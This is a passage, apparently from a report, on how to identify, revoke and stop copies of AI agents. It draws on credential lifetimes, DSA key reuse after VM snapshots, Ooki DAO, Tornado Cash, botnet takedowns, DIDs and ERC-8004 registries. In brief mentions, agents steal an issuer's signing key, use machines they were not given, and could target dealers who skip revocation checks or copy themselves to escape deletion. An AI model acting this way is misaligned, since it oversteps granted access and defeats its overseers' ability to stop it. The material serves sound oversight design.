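Cangialosi and colleagues mention Keyless SSL, a system that offers some of the benefits of sharing a key without handing it over. The website keeps its key on its own server, and the hosting company can accept visitors' connections without a copy of it. The purchasing agent could work similarly. The coordinator would hold the only key, and each copy of the agent would ask it to sign orders. The dealer still couldn't tell which copy was behind an order, but the coordinator could find out from its log. The coordinator could also refuse to sign anything more for copy 11 without affecting the other 16.

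Keys can also spread by accident. Operators often save a *snapshot* of a virtual machine, including everything in its memory, and start new machines from it. This would be a quick way to make 17 copies of an agent, but it would also copy any secret key in memory and the state of the random number generator.

In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) started a virtual machine from a snapshot with Firefox open and visited a secure website. They then restarted it from the same snapshot and visited another. Unless they moved the mouse enough to add new randomness, Firefox sent both sites the same secret number for protecting the connection. One site could therefore have decrypted the user's traffic with the other.

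They also managed to extract the secret key from an Apache web server that used a signature method called DSA. For each signature, DSA needs a new random number *k*. If *x* is the secret key, *h* is the hash of the message and *r* is a number computed from *k*, the signature consists of *r* and

*s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k*

(All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number.) If the server starts twice from one snapshot and uses the same *k* for two different messages, *r* is also the same both times. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

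*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

and then

*x* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁)/*r*

An attacker who has both messages and both signatures knows everything on the right-hand side and can therefore compute the secret key. A dealer who received orders from copies 11 and 12 of the purchasing agent might then be able to forge orders from the furniture maker.

Some newer signature methods avoid this by computing *k* from the secret key and the message. They don't solve a related problem that arises when each copy makes its own key pair after it starts. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux produced identical random numbers every time it resumed from a snapshot. If that happened to the purchasing agent, all 17 copies could generate the same "individual" key, and the operator might not notice until it tried to revoke one copy's key. Linux can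 now refresh its random numbers when the host signals that a machine is a clone, but the operator has to use a host that sends the signal.

### How much a swarm can do before its credential expires

Short-lived credentials put a limit on how much harm an agent can do after someone decides to stop it. If *N* copies each take *a* actions per second and their credentials have *T* seconds left, the most they can do is

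*N* × *a* × *T*

The table gives the results for a thousand copies that each take one action per second.

| Time left on the credential | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300,000 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million |
| 6 days | 518.4 million |
| 160 hours (Let's Encrypt's short certificates) | 576 million |
| 47 days | 4.1 billion |
| 90 days | 7.8 billion |

Six days is a very long time for a swarm, though it is short for a website, which usually has one owner and doesn't buy things. The real numbers would usually be lower, because a credential is on average halfway through its life when something goes wrong and few agents work without pause.

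Revocation can stop a credential from being used before it expires, but only with dealers who check. For example, a thousand copies might each place one order a second, spread evenly across dealers, using six-day credentials that the issuer revokes immediately. If 95% of dealers learn of the revocation within five minutes and 5% never do, the copies can still place about 26 million orders. With five-minute credentials and no revocation, they could place 300,000. A few careless dealers are enough to make revocation much less effective than a short lifetime, and an agent that could identify the dealers who don't check would send all its orders to them.

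The limit only applies once the issuer stops renewing the credentials, which it has no reason to do until someone notices a problem. If noticing takes two hours, the thousand copies can take up to 525.6 million actions with six-day credentials and 7.5 million with five-minute ones. Cutting the lifetime further, to one minute, would lower the maximum by only another 240,000. Beyond that point, it makes more sense to spend money on noticing problems faster. In Philadelphia, where it took two months to detect and report the false tip, a shorter credential would have made little difference.

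The number of copies sharing a credential matters as much as the credential's lifetime. If an agent could share its credential with new copies, and the number of copies doubled every minute, they would take 1,860 actions in the first five minutes and nearly 63 million in the first 20. An issuer can prevent this by giving each copy its own credential and setting a fixed limit on how many it issues.

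The formula also counts every action equally, though a single order from copy 11 cost somebody €48,000. A credential that expired at 10:41 would not have stopped an order placed at 10:40. A lower spending limit or a second approval for new delivery addresses would help more against this kind of harm.

### An issuer that can never go offline

Agents with very short-lived credentials depend on their issuer all day. If agents renew halfway through a credential's lifetime, one with a five-minute credential can keep working for at least two and a half minutes after its issuer goes offline, and one with a 160-hour Let's Encrypt certificate can keep working for more than three days. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is offline for almost nine hours a year. If those hours came in one stretch, they would be a minor nuisance with 160-hour certificates, but with five-minute credentials every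 agent would stop for nearly all of that time.

The workload seems manageable. A million copies renewing every two and a half minutes would send about 6,700 requests a second. At the peak, Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 OCSP requests a second, and another company's network answered most of the rest from stored replies. A renewal takes more work than an OCSP request, because the issuer has to sign a new credential each time instead of reusing a stored reply.

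Browser makers used the same worry about outages to defend soft-fail, arguing that if browsers rejected every certificate they couldn't check, the status services would become single points of failure and attractive targets. Liu and colleagues replied that many servers can hand out stored copies of the same answers. That works for revocation lists and OCSP replies, which stay valid for hours or days, but not for a credential that has to be reissued every few minutes.

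Dealers could keep business going during an outage by accepting recently expired credentials. But an hour's grace turns a five-minute credential into a 65-minute one, and the thousand copies could then take 3.9 million actions instead of 300,000. An attacker might also knock the issuer offline to get the extra hour.

A second issuer is a better backup. Websites already have this option because Google's authority also offers short-lived certificates, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. For agents, the two issuers would have to tell each other whenever they cut off a copy. Otherwise, copy 11 could go to the second issuer after the first had refused to renew its credential. Keeping two issuers in agreement is still much easier than notifying thousands of dealers.

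None of this limits an intruder who gets hold of the issuer's signing key, as happened at DigiNotar and again when OpenAI's agents stole the key to their internal server. The intruder can make a new credential whenever the old one expires. Five-minute credentials may even increase the risk, because the signing key has to be in use all the time. The usual precaution is to keep the root key offline and use it only to approve a second key for everyday signing. If an intruder steals the everyday key, the issuer can revoke it and approve another. Dealers then don't have to change which root they accept, but they do have to find out about the revocation.

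## Ooki DAO, Tornado Cash and botnet removals: software running on many machines

Revoking an agent's credential does not stop the agent from running. Courts and police were trying to stop software spread over many machines well before AI agents existed, and their attempts show who they can reach and how much of the software keeps running afterwards.

### Programs that nobody can change

A *blockchain* is a record that many computers, called nodes, each keep and update. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also hold programs called *smart contracts*, each with its own address. To use one, a person sends a signed message to its address and pays a small fee. One node puts the message into the next batch of transactions, called a *block*. Every node that checks the block then runs the contract's code on the same input and rejects the block if the results don't match. The contract keeps running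 even if a thousand nodes are switched off, as long as enough others continue.

Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on Ethereum, so developers who want to make changes later have to plan for them. They can include a function that lets the holder of a key pause the contract. They can also have users call a small contract that passes each message to a second contract, which the key holder can replace with another. If the code has no such function, or the developers have given up the key, even they can't change or withdraw the contract.

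Node operators could still agree to change the record itself. Most Ethereum node operators did so in 2016 to reverse a theft of about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency) from an investment fund. Some refused and continued with the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. A court that wanted to remove a contract this way would need strangers in dozens of countries to cooperate.

### Ooki DAO

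A company called bZeroX ran a trading program on Ethereum from June 2019. Users put up collateral and borrowed more to bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. The company had *administrator keys* that let it update the code, pause trading and move the funds in the contracts. In August 2021 it handed control of the keys to a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), a group whose members vote with tokens on a blockchain. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO. The program kept working as before and charging fees.

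The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, made the change to escape regulation. In September 2022 it settled with them and their company for $250,000. It also sued the DAO for running an unregistered exchange and failing to check who its customers were.

The CFTC first had to notify a defendant with no address and no named officers. It sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's discussion forum, where someone soon acknowledged the case. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected that the DAO was a technology and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable.

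Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued the company for what it did with the keys, so it could sue the token holders as a group now that they controlled the same keys. Orrick had learned at a hearing that both founders held tokens, so in *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) he told the CFTC to serve the founders as well.

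The law that the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. In California, a group is an unincorporated association if its members share a common purpose and use a common name, and if fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. Orrick found that the token holders' purpose was to govern the DAO, and that those who abstained or lost a vote still shared it, since anyone who didn't want the power could have sold their tokens. He also found that fairness required recognising the group because the program was operating without registration and "someone must be responsible".

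Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In the court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick took the CFTC's properly pleaded facts as true, held that the DAO was a person under the law and fined it $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. An uncontested judgment is weaker support for later cases, although the outside groups did argue the legal points. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a cryptocurrency firm's lawyer on the likely reason nobody appeared, which is that anyone who did would have shown that they were a member and might then have had to pay.

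It is still unclear which members would have to pay. The CFTC considered anyone who voted with a token a member, and Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes it calling a vote an "unambiguous way" of joining. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, Orrick did not explicitly adopt the claim that voters are liable for the judgment, but he hinted that holding a token might be enough to make someone a member. Another California court went further in a suit over the same trading program. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* reports that the court ruled, at an early stage of the case, that anyone who held a governance token at the time could be jointly and severally liable for the harm, which means that someone with a few tokens could in theory owe the whole loss.

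A blockchain shows a token holder's wallet address but not their name, so in practice the two founders, whose names the CFTC already had, were the most exposed. According to CFTC (2023), its settlement made them liable, as members of the DAO, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

Orrick also ordered the DAO to take down its website, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. Since the DAO might ignore him, the court's *Judgment* (2023) also applied to any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of it. These companies had to remove the pages, preserve documents about the site and tell the CFTC about any other site that the DAO controlled. The last duty helps a regulator find the replacements for anything that can be copied.

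The judgment put no duty on the operators of Ethereum's nodes. With the website gone, anyone with the right software could still send messages directly to the contracts. The token holders could have voted to use their keys to pause trading, but it is hard for a court to make anonymous people vote.

### Tornado Cash and the sanctions

Ooki DAO had keys to its contracts, but the contracts at the centre of the Tornado Cash dispute no longer had working keys, so no vote or court order could pause them.

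Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides who is paying whom. A user deposits a fixed amount of cryptocurrency in a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user submits a mathematical proof from a new wallet that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays out. This protects people who don't want strangers to see their finances, but it also helps thieves hide where stolen money goes.

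In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The listing included wallet addresses and the website's address, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The sanctions law allows the government to block property, and six users sued, arguing that smart contracts that nobody can change are not property. The trial court sided with the Treasury. It held that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned the DAO money, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains.

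The sanctions made Tornado Cash harder to use while they lasted, but they couldn't shut it down. In late 2022 most new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out transactions involving the listed addresses, but a user only had to wait for a block from another source. If three-quarters of blocks exclude a transaction and a new block appears every 12 seconds, the average wait is four blocks, or 48 seconds.

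In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could exclude anyone else from using these contracts. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) adds that the court found the contracts' creators could not own or control them either. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

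The decision applied one law, and only to contracts that nobody can change. A contract with working keys, such as Ooki DAO's, might well count as property. So might an AI agent on a rented server, since its operator can turn it off and refuse to let others use it.

### Prosecuting the developers

Meanwhile, prosecutors pursued Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court system's summary, De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, puts the laundered money at $1.2 billion from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion on a looser count. The Lazarus Group stole almost $450 million of it from the online game Axie Infinity in a single theft.

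Pertsev argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that the design of the contracts made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court answered that he and his co-founders had chosen that design, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. It also relied on his conduct after the launch, when he took part in chat groups that discussed stolen money going into Tornado Cash and kept developing it until his arrest.

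The American sanctions failed because the contracts lacked controls, but the Dutch court held that same lack against their designer. The rulings are consistent because the Fifth Circuit was deciding whether anyone could own the contracts, while the Dutch court was judging what a person had done in building and maintaining them.

DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares him to a manufacturer whose car is used for a getaway. The comparison leaves out that he kept improving the service after learning who was using it. She makes a better point when she asks whether a developer should answer forever for code that he can't change, since people still use the contracts. It makes sense to hold him responsible for releasing the code without controls and for his later work on it, but blaming him for a deposit made while he was in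 jail is much harder to defend.

The website was the part the developers could still change. In *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025), Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin developer who attended a preliminary appeal hearing, describes a dispute over how many transactions went through it. Prosecutors had said that most did, though users could bypass it. The defence replied that this claim rested on 123 records from one week at one *relayer*, a service that submits withdrawals on users' behalf. If thieves mostly bypassed the website, blocking them there would have achieved little.

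Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not announced a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027.

In the United States, a jury convicted his co-founder Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on both. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes his defence that a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses, like a hammer, is not criminal in itself. Storm also pointed to the developers' efforts to block users in certain places. The contracts kept running throughout both trials, and the jury's split leaves it uncertain how much responsibility an American developer bears for what strangers do with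 such a tool.

### Deleting Emotet and PlugX

A *botnet* is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Unlike a contract on Ethereum, the program on an infected computer normally gets its commands from a server, so anyone who takes over that server can send the program new ones.

The Emotet malware spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of its servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States. Police replaced a file on the servers with one written by German investigators, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The new file cut the computers off from the criminals and contained a timer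 that removed Emotet on 25 April.

The police needed separate legal authority to seize the servers and to change software on victims' computers. Seizing servers is ordinary police work under each country's own rules. The authority to change victims' software is more doubtful, because nobody asked the owners and most of them lived outside the countries involved. The Justice Department was careful to say that foreign police, not the FBI, had put the new file on the overseas servers.

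Deleting Emotet didn't remove other malware it had already installed or stop the criminals from starting again. By November 2021 they were building a new Emotet botnet with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

PlugX is a spying program that hackers working for the Chinese state used for years. One version spread through USB drives and contacted a single internet address for instructions. The French security company Sekoia took over that address in 2023 for $7 and found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French authorities led an effort to use the command. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used it on about 4,258 computers in the United States.

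The FBI had clearer authority to delete the PlugX malware than the police had in the Emotet case. Since 2016, Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The FBI obtained nine warrants under this rule between August 2024 and January 2025. It first tested that the deletion command removed only PlugX, and told owners about the deletion through their internet providers.

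The warrants covered only computers in the United States, so other countries needed their own authority. The command also couldn't reach a computer that was offline, and an infected USB drive could bring PlugX back.

### Where each one could be stopped

| Case | Who the authorities found | What they could stop, and where | What they could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | Two founders; most token holders stayed anonymous | The website, through its hosts and registrars | Direct use of the contracts, unless token holders voted to pause them |
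| Tornado Cash | The developers | The developers' own work and, for a time, lawful use by Americans | The contracts |
| Emotet | The servers and some suspects in Ukraine | The program on each infected machine, through its update server | Other malware, and a new botnet ten months later |
| PlugX | A hacking group out of reach in China | The program on each American machine that could receive the command | Offline machines, USB drives and machines abroad without local authority |

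The authorities had the most success against the botnets, even though they often couldn't arrest anyone, because a server controlled the copies. In the Tornado Cash cases, they brought the developers to court but couldn't stop the copies. Finding the person responsible, which victims need for compensation, is a separate problem from stopping the software, which is needed to protect future victims.

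### Applying this to AI agents

Orrick's reasoning carries over well to AI agents because he asked who held the keys that controlled the software. If the software firm handed its purchasing agent to a hundred clients who governed it by vote, a court could treat the clients as an association that can be sued for what the agent did. The court could also allow them to be served through whatever inbox the agent uses to take orders. The clients would then have good reason to form a company before taking over the agent, so that a €48,000 loss didn't fall on whichever of them the dealer found.

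The Dutch court's argument that a developer should include a means of stopping abuse applies most directly to open-weight models, which their developers can't recall. But the court also found that Tornado Cash had no barriers against criminals and suited their needs. That would be hard to say of a general model that millions of people use for homework and email. A developer who released an agent built for fraud would be much closer to Pertsev's position.

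A contract's fixed rules also make its developer easier to judge, because anyone can read the Tornado Cash code and work out what it will do with stolen money. Since nobody can predict from a model's weights that copy 11 will order laptops at 10:40, a court would have to ask what testing the developer and operator did and what warnings they had.

Copies of an AI agent also differ from copies of a smart contract because each agent can act separately. Thousands of Ethereum nodes run the same contract on the same message and produce a single payment, whereas a thousand copies of a purchasing agent can place a thousand different orders. Stopping 90% of the agents could therefore prevent most of the harm, even though stopping 90% of the nodes might not affect Tornado Cash.

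Agents are also easier to stop than smart contracts, because they need processors for as long as they work. Once a contract is on Ethereum, its users pay a fee for each use and nobody has to pay to keep it available. But if each of the 18 instances costs €2 an hour, somebody has to pay €864 a day to keep them all running, and the operators of the three data centres know whose account it is. A judge could order those operators to stop the instances, just as Orrick ordered web hosts to remove a site. Courts and regulators therefore have a way to stop agents that they never had with Tornado Cash, though it becomes less effective as capable models become small enough to run on a laptop.

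It also fails if the agents use machines that don't belong to their operator, as some did in the Hugging Face intrusion. That looks much more like a botnet, and an American judge could probably authorise a search of the hacked machines under Rule 41. Deleting the agents would still be harder than deleting PlugX, which had a delete command that always worked. An agent might have no such command, or might already have copied itself to another machine.

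Police who manage to end a copy may destroy the best evidence of why it acted. Deleting PlugX destroyed little evidence, since every copy of a given version contained the same code, but no other copy had copy 11's memory. An order to a data centre should therefore require it to save the copy's state for a rerun before ending the process, much as the Ooki judgment required web hosts to preserve their documents. A public blockchain registry of agents would not be enough for a rerun, because its entry for copy 11 could last for decades but might not include anything the copy had read.

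## Decentralized identifiers and public agent registries

A blockchain registry can give agents names that no company or government has to issue, though it may not record what a particular copy read. The main web standard for such names is the *decentralized identifier*, or DID. Anyone can create a DID on their own, unlike a website's certificate, which an authority must sign.

The World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C (2022), made version 1.0 of its decentralized identifier (DID) specification an official web standard in July 2022. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) is a near-final update, which W3C opened to trial implementations in March 2026. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026) covers how software looks up a DID. It was still a working draft in April, and version 1.1 can't become official until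 DID Resolution has passed its own trials.

### How a dealer checks a DID

A DID looks like `did:example:123456789abcdefghi`. The middle part names a *method*, the set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating identifiers. The last part distinguishes this identifier from others that use the same method. Some methods keep their records on a blockchain, and others use an ordinary database or website.

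Looking up a DID produces a *DID document*, a short file that lists public keys and the purpose of each. One key might be for proving control of the DID and another for signing credentials. The *subject* is whatever the DID refers to, which can be a person, a company or an agent. The *controller* is whoever can change the document. The furniture maker could control a DID whose subject is copy 11.

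A *verifiable credential* is a credential in a standard format that different companies' software can read. The current version, 2.0, became a W3C standard in May 2025.

Suppose the furniture maker and copy 11 each have a DID, and the furniture maker has issued copy 11 a credential for orders up to €50,000. Copy 11 sends the laptop dealer an order with the credential attached. The dealer's software looks up copy 11's DID, takes a key from the DID's document and uses the random-number check to confirm that the sender has the matching secret key. It then looks up the furniture maker's DID and checks the credential's signature with a key from that DID's document. Finally, it checks the credential's dates and spending limit, and whether the furniture maker has revoked it.

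None of this shows that the second DID belongs to the furniture maker, because anyone can create a DID and claim it is the maker's. The dealer has to learn the maker's DID some other way, such as from an earlier contract.

### Changing a key or revoking a credential

If a thief steals copy 11's secret key, the controller can publish a new DID document with a different key. The DID stays the same, so copy 11 keeps its credentials. A website in the same position would need a new certificate, because a web certificate names a particular key. Dealers who saved the old DID document will still accept the thief's signatures until they fetch the new one.

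Some DID methods don't let the controller change keys and keep the same DID. Under `did:key`, the identifier is the public key in another format, so a new key means a new DID. The controller can deactivate a DID if the method allows it.

An issuer can revoke a single credential by using a status list. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines the format, which W3C made a standard in May 2025. The issuer keeps a long string of bits, all initially 0, and gives each credential a random position in it. The credential contains that position and the list's web address. To revoke a credential, the issuer changes its bit to 1, then signs and publishes the list again.

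With only eight positions, a list with nothing revoked would be 00000000. If copy 11's credential had position 5, counting from 0 on the left, revoking it would change the list to 00000100.

Real lists have at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. The dealer downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential the dealer is checking, whereas with OCSP it could. The issuer can suggest how long to keep a downloaded list. If it suggests an hour, a revoked credential may keep working for an hour.

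Revocation is permanent, but an issuer can keep a separate list for reversible suspensions. At 10:41, when nobody knows yet what went wrong, the furniture maker could suspend all 18 instances and restore the harmless ones later.

Each bit covers one credential and nothing else. If copy 11 has another credential for collecting deliveries, that one remains valid.

### One DID for all copies, or one for each

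The DID standard doesn't specify what should happen when someone copies an agent. A controller can use a DID for anything, and anyone can have as many DIDs as they like.

The simplest arrangement is one DID for the coordinator and all 17 copies. If they also share a secret key, nobody can tell their signatures apart. But a DID document can list many keys, so the operator can give each instance its own. Sporny and colleagues describe a parent who controls a child's DID document. The child can log in with an approved device but may not be able to approve another one. Similarly, if copy 11 can't edit the document, it could sign orders but not add keys for new copies. Anyone who reads the document can count the keys, though, so competitors can estimate how many copies the firm runs.

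Alternatively, each copy can create its own DID. Suppliers then see 18 seemingly unrelated buyers and can't work out how much the furniture maker is buying in total. But a dealer who bans copy 11 has no reason to ban copy 12, and copy 11 can return under a new DID, as we would expect from Douceur's results.

In a third arrangement, the coordinator has a parent DID and issues a credential to each copy's own DID. A dealer who checks the credential learns which copy is ordering and who it belongs to. The coordinator can revoke one copy's credential, and the furniture maker can cut off all the copies by revoking the coordinator's. However, copy 11 can still pass for an unrelated agent wherever nobody asks for its credential.

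| Arrangement | Who controls the keys | What an outsider can infer | What revocation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DID and one shared key | Every copy holds the same key | The copies belong together, but not which one acted | All copies |
| One DID with a key for each copy | Each copy holds its own; the operator decides which keys to list | Which copy acted, and roughly how many there are | One copy or all of them |
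| A separate DID for each copy | Each copy | Nothing that links the copies | One copy, until it creates another DID |
| A parent DID that issues credentials to children | Each copy holds its own; the parent decides which copies get credentials | Which copy acted and who its parent is, if it shows the credential | One copy, or all of them where dealers check the whole chain |

The parent arrangement probably suits the furniture maker best, because it lets the firm stop one copy or all of them without publishing a list of every copy. It fails if the operator starts the copies from a snapshot containing a secret key, because several copies would then share an identity meant for one.

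### ERC-8004: a registry on public blockchains

The first widely used blockchain standard for agent identity is ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a file describing the agent. The file can list web addresses, a payment wallet and a DID.
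- The Reputation Registry stores ratings.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who puts up a deposit and runs the job again.

An agent's owner can sell its token, and past ratings stay attached to the token's number. Someone could therefore build up a good record with small, honest orders and then sell the token to a fraudster. A token also doesn't correspond to one instance, because 18 copies may be answering at the web address in the file.

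Nobody can delete the record of a registration. This protects honest owners from exclusion, but the laptop dealer can't have copy 11's record removed and can only refuse to do business with it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
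| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 registrations on 26 networks in August. Their total is hard to compare with Xiong and colleagues' total because it came from a public statistics service, which showed fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues had found there three months earlier.

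Registering an agent is cheap, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that the less an entry costs to create, the less it means. Even Ethereum, by far the most expensive of the networks the paper compares, ranks third in registrations.

It is also hard to tell how many owners there are. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) looked at the first 10,000 agents, which all appeared within eight hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held 51.4% of the agents.

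Agents registered to one wallet can have different owners. One wallet on Base received 6,975 registrations and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues link it to Nookplot, a platform that registers agents and hands them out, so counting its agents as one owner's would be wrong.

Ownership looks much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where a reader could make the opposite mistake and count one operator as many. Two template descriptions cover 85.2% of the agents there that have a usable description. This could be because one platform has thousands of customers or because one operator has thousands of wallets.

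### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

The ratings are even less reliable than the registrations. The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another wallet and rate it from there. An earlier draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, required reviewers to have the agent's permission, although the designers expected this to stop only part of the spam. The contract that Xiong and colleagues studied doesn't require permission. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without proof of payment or a link to a task.

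Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and buyers look for an average of at least *t*. If ratings can't go above 100, the number of perfect ratings the owner has to add is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs 4 × 5/10 = 2 perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent in the study needed one, which would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base.

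The contract allows ratings far outside the range from 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

The designers expected buyers to choose whose ratings to count and other companies to publish better scores, and they never recommended relying on a plain average. The service Helixa already calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only the people who use Helixa.

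To look for fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first put money into each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. This method could wrongly flag people, since an exchange may pay many customers from one wallet. But the largest groups of flagged reviewers also worked through long series of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which doesn't look much like customers reviewing purchases.

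Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each principal's influence on a score rather than each wallet's, which requires finding out which wallets belong to the same principal. *AgentValve* (2026) instead proposes a network of trust between agents, much like the social-graph methods that limit Sybil identities. Adding fake agents to a group can't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to it. The Validation Registry might provide better evidence than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three main networks.

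### KYA-OS and company credentials

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) uses DIDs and verifiable credentials to show which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission, without depending on a single public list. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) sets out three levels of compliance. The first uses existing login identifiers. The second adds full DID checks, delegation credentials and revocation. The third adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's whole life cycle. A dealer who hears that an agent complies with KYA-OS should ask which level it meets, because revocation starts at the second level.

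In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers while the merchant checked the agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission. This shows the system can work when everyone cooperates. The foundation's announcement includes no figures on how many merchants use the system or how well it withstands attack, so its record can't be compared with that of ERC-8004.

A DID in a delegation credential may belong to someone unknown to the party checking it. One way to link the DID to a named company is through the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the 20-character codes that banks and regulators use to identify companies. GLEIF also supports the vLEI, a digital credential that ties such a code to an organisation and to people who act for it. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies now working on verifiable trust for agents.

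If the furniture maker used its company credential to authorise the coordinator, the dealer could follow the chain from copy 11 back to a registered company. The dealer would then know whom to sue, but not whether the company could pay damages. The drawback is some centralization, since every vLEI depends on GLEIF and the issuers it approves.

### Code, behaviour, keys and ownership

*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, published in October 2026, combines four kinds of evidence about an agent. A hash identifies the agent's weights, and a record of its behaviour includes response time and refusals. A DID gives the agent a key, and a signed credential ties the agent to a human owner who sets its limits.

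Telling copies of an agent apart depends mostly on the key. All 18 instances of the purchasing agent have the same weights and therefore the same hash, and they will usually behave much alike. If copying the agent also copies its secret key, none of the four reliably distinguishes copy 11 from copy 12.

The behaviour record is meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system allows a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm, but a substitute model that took 230 milliseconds would pass.

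Averages can also hide a single bad act. If 99 of the purchasing agent's orders average €5,000, adding one €48,000 order raises the average to only €5,430.

The paper includes a theorem that this check detects a swapped model if the swap changes some measured behaviour by more than the allowed amount. An experiment would be needed to show whether real swaps do so.

The owner can revoke the agent's authority early. Trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, before going through, to give the owner time to do this. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to send it within the first 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. The paper's proof wrongly assumes that any revocation sent during the wait is in time, although in the paper's own example one sent after 50 blocks may be too late.

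These limits apply only to actions that go through the smart contract. If copy 11 emails the laptop dealer and asks for 30 days' credit, the order never reaches the contract.

The paper supports its proposal only with the theorems and an invented example. It reports no implementation or experiment, although many of the parts the proposal would use, such as DIDs and verifiable credentials, already exist.

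### Is it worth doing without a central issuer?

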